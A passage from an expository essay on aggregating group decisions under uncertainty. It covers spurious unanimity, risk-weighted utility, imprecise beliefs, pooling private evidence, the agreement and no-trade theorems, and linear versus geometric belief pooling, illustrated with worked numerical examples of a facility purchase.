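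That theory comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains it with a man who can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of giving him a utility of 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. We can work out its expected utility in steps. He is certain to get at least 1. He has an 80 percent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 percent chance of at least another 2, and a 1 percent chance of a final 1:

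1 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

This is slightly better than the stable job. Buchak proposes passing each of these probabilities through a *risk function* r before multiplying. If r(p) = p², the 80 percent chance counts for 0.64 and the 30 percent chance for 0.09, and the start-up is worth only 3.10. If r(p) = √p, uncertain gains count for more and the start-up is worth 4.88. Two people with the same utilities and beliefs can therefore choose different jobs.

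With only two possible outcomes, the formula is

value = u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)]

where p is the probability of the best outcome. Now suppose A and B value units along a straight line and agree that the two states are equally likely, but both have r(0.5) = 0.8. Each values the facility at 0.8 × 10 = 8 units, so both vote to buy. These are exactly the numbers they had when their beliefs were 0.8 and 0.2. Their weights on winning add up to 1.6, which would be impossible if they were probabilities from one shared belief.

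With Buchak's example risk function r(p) = p², a member accepts the facility purchase if p is above 0.775, the same threshold as for square-root utility. With her other example, r(p) = √p, the threshold is 0.36, the same as for squared utility. An approver who knows only how a member votes on this purchase at different odds therefore can't tell whether its attitude to risk comes from its utility curve or its risk function.

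To find out whether A's vote depends on an unusual belief, the approver can also offer B's side of the purchase to A, which would then get the 10 units in state 2. If A has linear utility and gives state 1 a probability of 0.8, it refuses, because it expects only 2 units. If A thinks the odds are even but either gives its best outcome a weight of 0.8 or has squared utility, it accepts both sides. Accepting both shows that A is risk-seeking, because a member that isn't can't expect to gain from both. Refusing one side is weaker evidence about A's attitude to risk, because a risk-seeker with a strong belief would refuse it too.

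To tell the two appetites apart, the approver can offer a coin toss for one unit with a fee of 0.1. Starting from 6 units, the member ends up with 6.9 or 4.9. The member with squared utility declines, because its average utility would be 35.81, just below the 36 it has now. The member with the weight of 0.8 values the toss at 4.9 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.5 units and accepts. A smooth utility curve is nearly straight over small stakes, but the extra weight on winning doesn't shrink with the stakes. A bookmaker could sell such tosses to A and B on opposite sides and keep the fees without risk, even though A and B share a belief.

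*Betting Under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) covers a market in which all the agents share one set of probabilities and their total wealth is the same in every state. All are ordinary risk-averse expected-utility maximisers except one, who has a risk function as well as a concave utility curve. If his risk function is convex, as p² is, every efficient allocation gives everyone a sure amount. Otherwise, an efficient allocation can include bets. In one example with three agents, this agent exaggerates small chances of extreme outcomes, and the efficient allocation gives everyone a fixed amount with a probability of about 90 percent. In effect, the other two sell him a lottery ticket that covers the remaining 10 percent or so. *(No-)Betting Pareto Optima Under Rank-Dependent Utility* is about two agents who both have risk functions and concave utility curves. It gives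 a condition for efficient allocations to be free of betting that depends only on the risk functions, not on the utility curves.

Researchers disagree about whether A and B are then making a mistake. Beissner and colleagues regard the distorted weights as a failure to pursue one's own interests. They imagine a planner who pays to teach the agent statistics, which moves his weights back towards the true probabilities. If lessons moved A and B's weight from 0.8 to 0.6, two thirds of the way back to 0.5, they would no longer favour the facility. Buchak argues that how much someone cares about the better or worse possibilities is part of what he values, alongside his utilities, and that people who use such weights can be perfectly rational.

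The shared-belief test can't settle this, because Gilboa and colleagues define it for expected-utility maximisers. If the approver treats the members' weights as errors, the approver puts a shared probability of one half into the ordinary formula, each member expects 5 units, and the purchase fails. If the approver treats the weights as part of what the members value, the members apply their own weights to that probability, each gets a value of 8, and the purchase passes.

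### The same set of probabilities

A member may also be unable to give an exact probability. It might think only that the chance of state 1 is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent. Economists model such *imprecise beliefs* as a set of probabilities. Under a rule proposed by Truman Bewley, a member judges one option at least as good as another only if the first option's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. If some probabilities favour one option and some the other, the member reserves judgement.

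Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find that such members can agree spuriously even if they all have the same set. In their example two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. The status quo gives both of them a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob −70 in state A and 30 in state B. Both think that the probability p of state A is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The reform's expected utility is

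for Ann, 30p − 70(1 − p) = 100p − 70

for Bob, −70p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 100p

The reform's advantage over the status quo runs from −50 at p = 0.2 to +10 at p = 0.8 for Ann, and from +10 to −50 for Bob. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform is better for Ann at p = 0.8 and for Bob at p = 0.2.

Kurata and Nakamura consider requiring the group to respect this kind of agreement. Under their Pareto* principle, if no member judges X to be at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either. Here, that forbids the group to judge the status quo at least as good as the reform. But the average of Ann's and Bob's utilities under the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weights them equally should prefer the status quo whatever it believes. Ann and Bob agree only because each relies on a different part of the set they share.

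They prove that the problem is general. Suppose that for every member there is some pair of outcomes that only that member cares about. Then a group that follows the Pareto* principle can give weight to several members' utilities only if those members all assign the same single, exact probability to each state. If it gives weight to anyone with a wider set of probabilities, that person becomes a dictator, whose goals alone count, even if everyone else has the same set.

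Ann and Bob have failed to reject the reform, but they haven't voted for it. Whether this difference matters depends on the composite's rules. Suppose A and B have linear utility and the same set of probabilities, from 0.2 to 0.8. Each one's expected gain from buying the facility then runs from −4 to +2, so neither can conclude that keeping the units is at least as good as buying. A composite that goes ahead unless a member objects would buy the facility, but one that needs every member to be in favour would not.

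If the members have to vote yes or no, they need a way to choose when their probabilities conflict. Kurata and Nakamura discuss a family of rules that take a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities in the set. For A, the facility's lowest expected utility is 2 units and its highest is 8. If A gives the lowest a weight of α, it values the facility at 8 − 6α, which is above 6 whenever α is below one third. B's calculation is the same. Two members with the same set of probabilities and the same, fairly optimistic α would therefore both vote yes. But no single probability, in the set or outside it, would make both of them expect to gain, so this vote fails the shared-belief test.

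Kurata and Nakamura's remedy is to apply the Pareto* principle only where the members rank the relevant outcomes in the same way. Suppose that Ann and Bob would both get 30 from the reform in state A and −70 in state B. Ann thinks the probability of state A is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Bob rejects the reform and Ann can't make up her mind, so neither judges it at least as good as the status quo. Because they rank the outcomes in the same way, the group should respect this agreement. It would fail to do so if it adopted 0.8 as its only probability, since it would then prefer the reform. More generally, for any choice of one probability from each member's set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of the chosen probabilities. If we choose 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, the group's set must contain at least one probability from 0.3 to 0.6.

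A companion paper supports their diagnosis that the trouble comes from the members using different probabilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) gives the members known probabilities but undecided goals, so each member has a set of utility functions. If there are two outcomes such that all the members prefer the first to the second, the same principle no longer implies that the group has a dictator.

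### Which of these agreements are spurious

Read literally, Mongin's definition of spurious unanimity covers nearly every case in this section, because the members' reasons differ. Agnes and Barry have different beliefs, and A and B want opposite outcomes even when they share a belief. The shared-belief test is more selective:

| Agreement | Result of the shared-belief test |
|---|---|
| Facility, beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, straight-line or square-root utility | fail |
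| Agnes and Barry's start-up | pass |
| Facility, shared 50 percent, squared utility | pass |
| Facility, shared 50 percent, weight of 0.8 on winning | fail with probabilities, pass with the members' weights |
| Facility, both members optimistic about the same set of probabilities | fail |

Taken literally, Mongin's definition is too broad for an approver, who would have to distrust Agnes and Barry. The shared-belief test handles them well, and it catches the members who share a set of probabilities, which matches Kurata and Nakamura's own verdict. It does poorly on the third row, where nobody is wrong about anything but the composite still loses 2 units in every state.

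An approver can find such cases by running the test again with straight-line utilities, so that it compares expected units. Agnes and Barry's deal passes both times. A swap that only shares risk, such as the one that moves A from 9 and 3 units to 7 and 5, passes with the members' concave utilities but fails with straight-line ones, because the total is fixed and no shared belief can make both members expect more units. The facility purchase with squared utility gives the same results, but there the utilities are convex, so the members want the gamble itself.

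Whether A and B should be allowed to make the purchase depends on who owns the units. If A and B own them and enjoy the risk, the purchase is no worse in principle than a lottery ticket, though a bet on a coin toss would serve them better. If someone else owns the 12 units and has put A and B in charge of them, that owner has no reason to share their taste for gambling and should run the test with his own utility curve.

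## Pool the members' evidence before counting their votes

A gamble can pass the shared-belief test with risk-neutral members and still be certain to fail. This can happen when the members have different evidence, because the test uses their gains and losses but not that evidence.

Mongin shows the problem with an urn example, which a small change turns into a purchase. One ball in ten is white and the rest are black. A and B each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. A seller then offers them a purchase that gains each of them 4 units if exactly one of them drew white and loses each of them 6 otherwise. A and B want the same thing, and each knows everything except the other's draw.

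Suppose both drew white. A thinks that B's ball was very probably black, so it puts the chance of success at 90 percent and expects to gain

0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 units

B does the same sum, and both vote yes. But they have drawn two white balls, so the purchase is bound to fail and each will lose 6.

The purchase passes the shared-belief test because both members give success the same 90 percent chance. It also meets the strictest requirement so far, that everyone must gain under everyone's belief. The agreement isn't spurious in the usual sense, because A and B have the same goal and the same estimate. Mongin considered counting a unanimous preference whenever the members agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it, but he uses the urn to reject that rule.

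Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, discuss the same problem under the name *complementary ignorance*. In their example there are four possible states and three people, one of whom decides for the group. Each person privately learns that a different pair of the first three states can be ruled out. That leaves each of them with one of those three states and the fourth, and they all give the fourth a probability of one quarter. All three would bet against the fourth state, yet any two of them could work out together that it must be the true one. This can happen even if they start from the same beliefs. If everyone began by giving the first three states 0.3 each and the fourth 0.1, they would all arrive at one quarter for the fourth.

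Pivato and Tchouante add that someone who knows the members' beliefs in enough detail can already pool their evidence. In the urn example, A gives zero probability to every state in which A drew black, and B does the same for its own draw. An approver who asks which states each member has ruled out can therefore work out that both drew white, but one who asks only how likely the purchase is to pay off will get the same answer, 90 percent, from both members.

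### What the members can learn from each other's votes

A member who drew black thinks the purchase has a 10 percent chance and expects to lose 5 units. A member therefore votes yes if it drew white and no if it drew black, and anyone who knows the set-up can work out the draws from the votes:

| Votes | Draws | Result for each member if they buy |
|---|---|---|
| yes and yes | white and white | loses 6 |
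| yes and no | white and black | gains 4 |
| no and no | black and black | loses 6 |

The approver should buy only if the members disagree.

The members can use the table too. If they announce their votes, each learns that the other drew white, and both switch to no. Mongin points out that announcing these new judgements would change nothing further. He says the trouble arises when the members have different private information and don't tell each other the probabilities they reach, and the observer sees only those probabilities.

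One announcement isn't always enough. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, describe two risk-neutral traders who are considering a one-dollar bet on which of two states is true. A signal takes one of five values, with these probabilities:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 | Signal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
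| State 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The trader who would win in state 1 learns only whether the signal is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. The other learns only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". Suppose the signal is 3. The first trader knows it is 3 or 4 and gives state 1 a probability of 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. The other knows it is 2 or 3 and gives state 2 the same probability, so both accept the bet.

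At first, neither trader learns anything from the other's acceptance. The trader backing state 1 would have refused only at signal 5, the trader backing state 2 would have refused only at signal 1, and both already knew that the signal was neither. So both accept again, and this time each learns something. If the trader backing state 1 had seen "1 or 2", it would have learned from the other's first yes that the signal was 2, where state 1 has a probability of only one quarter, and it would have dropped out. By the same reasoning, the trader backing state 2 would have dropped out at signal 4. Two rounds of acceptance therefore leave only signal 3, where the odds are even. The bet is now worth nothing to either trader, and any fee or slight dislike of risk would make them both refuse. In Milgrom and Stokey's account, fully rational traders do all this reasoning before they answer.

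Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of rounds, there is a case that needs more. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs a conversation in which two perfectly rational people take turns stating the probability of an event. The first four statements are all one quarter, and then both people settle on three quarters. The listener learns nothing from the first statement, because the speaker would have said one quarter whatever he had seen. Each of the next three lets the listener rule out cases in which the speaker would have been certain, but only the last changes the listener's estimate.

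If we swap success and failure and use the payoffs of +4 and −6, the speakers put the chance of success at three quarters four times in a row, so each expects to gain 1.5 units. Then both drop to one quarter and expect to lose 3.5. An approver who asked the members to confirm their votes only once or twice would have gone ahead.

### The facility purchase after an exchange of evidence

In the facility purchase, A gave state 1 a probability of 0.8 and B gave it 0.2. We need to know where those numbers came from to tell whether A and B would still agree after talking to each other.

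Suppose A and B started with the same *prior*, meaning the belief a member has before it sees any evidence, and that this prior was one half. A then saw something four times as likely in state 1 as in state 2, and B saw something four times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. Suppose too that their evidence is independent given the state, so that once we know the state, what A saw tells us nothing more about what B saw. Bayes' rule then lets us multiply the odds:

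odds of state 1 = prior odds × A's evidence × B's evidence = 1 × 4 × ¼ = 1

The pooled probability is one half. Each member now expects 5 units from the facility, less than the 6 it already has, so both reject the purchase.

The members can pool their evidence by telling each other only their probabilities. If A says "0.8", B can infer how strong A's evidence was and move to one half, and A can do the same with B's number. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) gives a general theorem that if the members' evidence is independent given the state, and they have talked until their beliefs agree, they hold the belief they would have reached by sharing all their evidence.

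The answer depends on the prior. If A and B had both started with a probability of 0.8 for state 1, A would have seen nothing useful and B's evidence would favour state 2 by 16 to 1, so the pooled probability of state 1 would be 0.2. B would still want the facility, but A would expect only 2 units from it and vote no. Whatever prior they share, pooling gives A and B the same belief, and no shared belief makes both of them want the facility.

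### The agreement theorem and the no-trade theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind in 1976. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's probability for the event is 0.8. Then both members know that the truth lies in a set of possibilities where A would assign 0.8 whatever evidence it had seen. Averaging over that evidence gives a prior probability of 0.8 for the event within this set. If B's 0.2 were also common knowledge, the same argument would give a prior probability of 0.2 within the same set, which is a contradiction.

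*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) examines assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem omits. For instance, it must be common knowledge among the members which prior they share and that each revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A designer who built all the members of a composite might be able to guarantee this, but strangers in a market usually can't.

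Members can reach agreement by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, show that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible observations each will always end up agreeing if they keep telling each other their current probabilities. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, gives a procedure that brings two honest Bayesians within ε of each other after on the order of 1/ε² messages, however much each of them knows. For a gap of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 messages.

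Milgrom and Stokey apply similar reasoning to trades. Their no-trade theorem has four conditions:

- No trader is risk-seeking.
- Before any private evidence arrived, there was no trade left that would have benefited everyone.
- The traders agree on how likely each piece of evidence is in each state.
- It is common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it.

Under these conditions, every trader must be indifferent between the trade and no trade, and traders who are strictly risk-averse don't trade at all.

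To see why, suppose everyone did expect to gain, and that this was common knowledge. Then there would be some event that they all knew had happened, within which each trader expected to gain whatever his evidence. Before seeing any evidence, they could have signed a contract to make this trade if that event occurred, and all of them would have expected to benefit, but there were no such trades left.

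The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. A's willingness to buy the facility should worry B, because A would agree only if it had reason to think B would lose.

The theorem allows traders to start with different priors about the states, provided they have already made all the bets they wanted to make. If A and B hold 6 units each, they meet this condition with a common prior of one half, but not with priors of 0.8 and 0.2, because they would want to bet against each other from the start. The theorem covers only trades among the members, so it doesn't apply to the urn, where A and B win or lose together against someone else.

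### Disagreements that survive an honest conversation

If A and B started with different priors and have seen no evidence, they have nothing to exchange, and both will still vote for the facility. Members can also differ in both priors and evidence. Suppose A's prior for state 1 was 0.7 and B's was 0.3, and each then saw modest evidence that moved them to 0.8 and 0.2. The two pieces of evidence are equally strong and cancel out, so a full exchange returns the members to 0.7 and 0.3. Each still expects 7 units and votes yes. Exchanging evidence removes only the disagreement that came from evidence, and the approver needs the shared-belief test for the rest.

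The approver can't tell from the votes alone how much of each member's opinion comes from its evidence and how much from its prior beliefs, so the approver should ask what each member believed before it saw its evidence. In an example from Yang's (2024) *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only their present opinions might trust them equally, but someone who knows their priors will trust Alice less, since she gave an outbreak only a 10 percent chance.

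Members who start out alike can also interpret the same news differently. In *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), Alice and Bob each have 5 units in each of three states, so neither needs insurance. They then receive public information more general than news that an event has happened, and they disagree about the odds. Alice moves to 5.30 units in one state and 4.81 in the other two, Bob takes the other side, and each expects to be better off. Limited computing power may have a similar effect. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) argues that agents who can't compute an equilibrium may trade where the classical theorems rule it out. But it counts any continuing change of strategy as trade, so it is only indirect evidence about bets. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, notes a large literature that relaxes the assumptions of a common prior, common knowledge and full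 rationality.

Members may also have evidence that they can't or won't share. A and B had no reason to hide their draws from the urn, since they wanted the same outcome. In the facility purchase, A needs B's vote, and B will vote yes only while it thinks state 2 is likely. A therefore does better if it hides its evidence for state 1, and B does better if it hides its evidence for state 2. If each suspects the other of this, neither has much reason to believe what the other reports, and their beliefs may stay at 0.8 and 0.2. The approver would then need evidence that it can check itself.

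### Gambles that every member would reject alone

Private evidence can also make members turn down a good purchase. In Mongin's original version of the urn, the event of interest is that an even number of the two balls are white. Suppose the purchase succeeds in that case, with the same gains and losses as before, and both members again drew white. Each thinks the other's ball was probably black, gives success a 10 percent chance, expects to lose 5 units and votes no. If they pooled their evidence, they would know that the purchase would gain each of them 4 units.

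In a less contrived case, the members have only weak evidence that points the same way. Suppose the prior chance of success is one half, and two members each have independent evidence that raises it to 58 percent. If each member gains 4 units from success and loses 6 from failure, voting yes makes sense only when the chance of success is above 60 percent, so both vote no. Pooling their evidence gives odds of (0.58/0.42)², or about 1.9, which is a 66 percent chance of success. Each member would then expect to gain about 0.56 units from the acquisition.

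Pooling works only if the members have seen different things. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90 percent of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. If both saw heads, each gives the heads-biased coin a probability of 90 percent. Once they tell each other what they saw, both move to about 94 percent. If they also said which flip they saw, they would move to about 99 percent if the flips were different, and back to 90 percent if they were the same. If a purchase needed a 95 percent chance, the decision would therefore depend on whether they saw the same flip, which can't be worked out from their votes or their probabilities.

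Returning to the urn in which exactly one white ball makes the purchase pay, we can change the proportion of white balls to see how much the members have to tell each other:

| Chance that a draw is white | A's estimate of success after white, and after black | A's vote after white, and after black | What B needs to hear to know A's draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 percent, 10 percent | yes, no | A's vote |
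| 0.45 | 55 percent, 45 percent | no, no | A's estimate |
| 0.5 | 50 percent, 50 percent | no, no | what A drew |

In the last two rows, both members always vote no, although about half the time the purchase would certainly have been profitable. The bottom row is equivalent to an example in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022), in which Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private and the outcome depends on whether the results differ. Both put the probability at one half from the start, and they would learn nothing by repeating that estimate to each other.

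Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that cases like the bottom row are rare. With probability 1, two people who exchange probabilities once reach the belief they would have reached by sharing their evidence. The table shows why, since any proportion other than exactly one half lets B work out A's draw from A's estimate. But B must be able to tell 50.1 percent from 49.9 percent and trust that A's figure is that precise. The online review makes a similar point about slightly loaded dice, and its author concludes that people who aren't ideal reasoners should share their observations as well as their beliefs.

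*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that agreement is a good guide to the pooled answer when the members' pieces of evidence are *substitutes*, meaning that each extra piece adds less than the one before. Draws from the evenly mixed urn are the opposite, since one draw alone gives no information and two together settle the question.

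Even people with the same goal often fail to share what only they know. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile tasks*, in which a group chooses between options and each member has been given different facts about them. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes findings that members of such groups mention facts that everyone has more often than facts that only they have, and tend to share information that supports the option they already favour. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models fail in many of the same ways. An approver therefore can't rely on discussion to pool the evidence, and may do better to collect each member's observations before anyone hears how the others mean to vote.

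## Compare the vote with what a single agent would choose

Members who have shared all their evidence may still disagree, as A and B did when they started from different priors. The approver can then ask what one agent would do in their place. The *single-agent benchmark* is the choice of an expected-utility maximiser that has one belief, p, and values each outcome at a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Such an agent takes option f over option g if

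Σ_s p(s) × Σ_i w_i × [U_i(f(s)) − U_i(g(s))] > 0

where w_i is the weight on member i, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A gamble passes the shared-belief test only if every member would gain. Here one member's gain can make up for another's loss, so the approver has to settle on a particular belief and particular weights.

For the facility purchase, let w be the weight on A. Buying changes the weighted sum by

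4w − 6(1 − w) = 10w − 6 in state 1

−6w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 10w in state 2

An agent that uses equal weights rejects the acquisition whatever it believes. An agent that puts a weight of 0.9 on A gains 3 in state 1 and loses 5 in state 2. If it assigns probability p to state 1, it buys when 3p > 5(1 − p), which means when p is above 0.625.

| Weight on A | Change in state 1 | Change in state 2 | The agent buys if p is |
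|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | never |
| 0.7 | +1 | −3 | above 0.75 |
| 0.9 | +3 | −5 | above 0.625 |
| 1 | +4 | −6 | above 0.6 |

So some unified agents would refuse and others would not. An agent whose weights favour A buys the facility only if it puts the probability of state 1 above 0.6. By symmetry, an agent whose weights favour B buys only if it puts that probability below 0.4. An agent that puts it anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 refuses at any weights. To buy, an agent has to favour one member's project and also lean towards that member's forecast.

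The approver can't work out which weights to use from the votes. Savage's theory gives each member its own utility scale, so a weight of 0.9 on A means something only if someone can compare A's units with B's. In the facility purchase, that weight makes one unit for A count as much as nine units for B. An owner who values a unit equally for either project should use equal weights, and an agent with those weights turns the facility down.

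Adding up the members' utilities doesn't completely remove their beliefs, either. Mongin reports a criticism, which he finds powerful, that the outcomes in these models are never really final, because each one consists of further uncertain consequences. The 10 units that the facility is worth to A depend on A's forecast of what its project will achieve, and B might disagree with that forecast.

### No single agent agrees with every unanimous vote

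A designer can't avoid these choices by finding a single agent that goes along with every unanimous vote, as Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) show in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*. They assume that the group's belief depends only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group respects unanimity when it combines beliefs, and that it never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another. The only way of combining beliefs that meets all these conditions is to adopt one member's belief. Economists call that member a dictator.

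Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 about a group of people who satisfy Savage's axioms and an observer who wants to satisfy them too while respecting every unanimous preference. Under fairly mild conditions, the observer has to copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If the observer must also respect unanimity when some people are indifferent, no such observer exists.

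The problem can be shown with two members. Suppose the single agent puts a weight of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, and can hold any belief.

1. Pick two outcomes that the agent values equally and the members rank in opposite order. Let c be that A gets 1 unit, and c′ that B gets 9 units. The agent values both at 0.9, but A prefers c and B prefers c′.
2. Pick an event that A thinks more likely than not and B thinks less likely than not. State 1 will do, since A gives it 0.8 and B gives it 0.2. If the members' beliefs were closer, the trick with the die would supply an event.
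3. Build Mongin's two acts from these. Option a yields c in state 1 and c′ in state 2, and option b yields the reverse.

A expects 0.8 units from option a and 0.2 from option b. B expects 7.2 units from a and 1.8 from b. Both strictly prefer a, but the agent gets 0.9 from either option in either state, so it is indifferent whatever it believes about the state. If option a also reduced each member's payoff by 0.1 units, both would still want it, but the agent would refuse it.

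The same construction works for any positive weights if the outcomes are chosen to suit them. The agent with a weight of 0.9 on A would buy the facility if it shared A's belief, but it would then disagree with the members about this other gamble. Changing its belief doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

The construction fails if the members have the same belief, because then there is no suitable event. It also fails if the agent gives B no weight, because then the agent is never indifferent between two outcomes that A ranks. But such an agent must also share A's belief. Otherwise, there would be some gamble with A's units that A liked and the agent didn't. Adding a unit for B in every state would make the vote for that gamble unanimous, and the agent would still refuse. So if A and B have different beliefs, the only single agent that agrees with all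 their unanimous votes is A or B.

### Members with vaguer beliefs

The problem eases a little if the members don't commit themselves to exact probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) describes a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues about members who each have a set of probabilities and reserve judgement when those probabilities conflict (Bewley's rule). A group can respect their unanimous judgements and still give everyone some weight if at least one probability lies in all their sets. For example, if A's set runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and B's from 0.45 to 0.65, the group can use any probabilities from 0.45 to 0.6.

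Nakamura's own theorem shows how fragile this is. He considers members who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each member attaches a number c(p) to every probability p, which is zero for the most plausible ones and higher for less plausible ones. The member judges f at least as good as g if, for every p,

expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p

An implausible probability can therefore block a judgement only if f does much worse than g under it. Even so, a group of such members that respects their unanimous judgements has to ignore someone unless there is a probability that all of them consider *most* plausible. If A finds 0.50 most plausible and B finds 0.51 most plausible, the group has to give one of them a weight of zero, even if each regards the other's figure as almost as good as its own.

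Kurata and Nakamura also ask when a group can have one exact belief. In their example where Ann and Bob want the same outcomes but have separate sets of probabilities, any single probability between 0.3 and 0.6 satisfies the restricted version of their Pareto* principle. If both sets run from 0.2 to 0.8, no single probability does. Neither member can rank some of the options, and the group has to leave those unranked too, whereas an expected-utility maximiser ranks every option. On this view, a single agent with an exact belief is the wrong benchmark for members who are unsure in the same way.

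### Restricting the Pareto principle and averaging the beliefs

The trouble comes from respecting every unanimous vote, so most responses respect fewer of them. In the paper that introduced the duel, Gilboa and colleagues propose a *restricted Pareto condition*. They call an option a lottery if all the members assign the same probability to every event its outcome depends on. The condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the members are. It doesn't apply to the facility purchase, because A and B disagree about the probability of state 1, but it would apply to a toss of a fair coin for their 12 units.

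They prove that a group meets this condition if and only if its utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its belief is a linear combination of their beliefs. John Harsanyi proved the part about utilities in 1955 for people who agree on all the probabilities. The part about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition covers only cases where the members' beliefs agree.

The proof starts from an event E that every member thinks exactly as likely as not. Every member is then indifferent between an option that yields x if E happens and y otherwise, and the option that yields the reverse. The group has to be indifferent too, so if it prefers x to y, it must also give E a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues go on to show that the group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and that the dependence is linear. Their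 condition allows negative coefficients, but slightly stronger versions rule them out and leave a weighted average, which is *linear pooling*:

p(s) = Σ_i β_i × P_i(s)

where the β_i are the weights on the members' beliefs and add up to 1. They need not match the weights on the members' utilities. For A and B, equal β's give a belief of 0.5, at which an agent refuses the facility whatever its utility weights.

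Gilboa and colleagues add a political reason for wanting a theorem like this. If nobody could combine the preferences of a whole society, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent those who voted against it.

### Geometric pooling and learning

Linear pooling goes wrong when the members learn something. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with a variant of the duel. The first man values his victory at 1 and his death at −5, as before, but the second is reckless and values his death at 0. There are three possible states. The first man is stronger in state 1. The second man wins in state 2 because he is stronger, and in state 3 because he has a better weapon.

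| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's belief | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, a victory for the first man is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 to the group, and a victory for the second is worth (−5 + 1)/2 = −2. No duel is worth 0. Everyone then learns that the second man has no better weapon, which rules out state 3. We can work out the group's new belief in two ways, either by letting each man update by Bayes' rule and pooling the results, or by pooling first and updating the pooled belief. The expected value of the duel to the group is

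| | Before the news | After it, if the men update and the group then pools | After it, if the group updates its own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | −0.75 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Geometric pooling | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

With linear pooling, the group would plan to allow the duel if this news arrived, but would refuse once it did. Dietrich warns that such a group can't carry out stable plans, and that others can exploit it with a series of bets sure to lose it money.

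The first man gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it only 0.3, so Bayes' rule, applied to the average of their beliefs, raises the first man's share of that average from one half to three quarters. If the group averages the men's new beliefs with equal weights, it loses this information. Dietrich points out that letting the weights depend on the members' current beliefs and values doesn't solve the problem, unless all the weight on beliefs goes to one member.

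*Geometric pooling* multiplies the members' probabilities instead, each raised to the power of its weight:

p(s) = k × Π_i P_i(s)^β_i

where k is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When a member learns something by Bayes' rule, it drops the states that the news excludes and divides its other probabilities by a constant. Those constants change the product by the same factor in every remaining state, and k cancels the factor. So it makes no difference whether the group pools first or updates first.

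Dietrich proved that, when there are at least three states and the members' values stay fixed, a group meets four conditions if and only if it combines utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically. The group must maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, change its preferences continuously as the members' preferences change, and respect unanimous indifference when the members agree about the probability of everything. The facility purchase has only two states, so any event that the members learn either gives no new information or settles which state is true, and linear pooling is then safe.

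Dietrich's unanimity condition is narrower than the restricted Pareto condition that Gilboa and colleagues use. Suppose everyone in a group wants Britain to stay in the European Union because they are all confident that leaving would harm the economy. Some think the government's advisers have said so and are right, while the others think the advisers have denied it and are wrong. Since they all give the same probability to economic harm, the restricted Pareto condition counts their agreement. Dietrich calls this unanimity indirectly spurious, and he avoids it by counting agreement only among members who don't disagree about anything.

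### Which belief to give the agent

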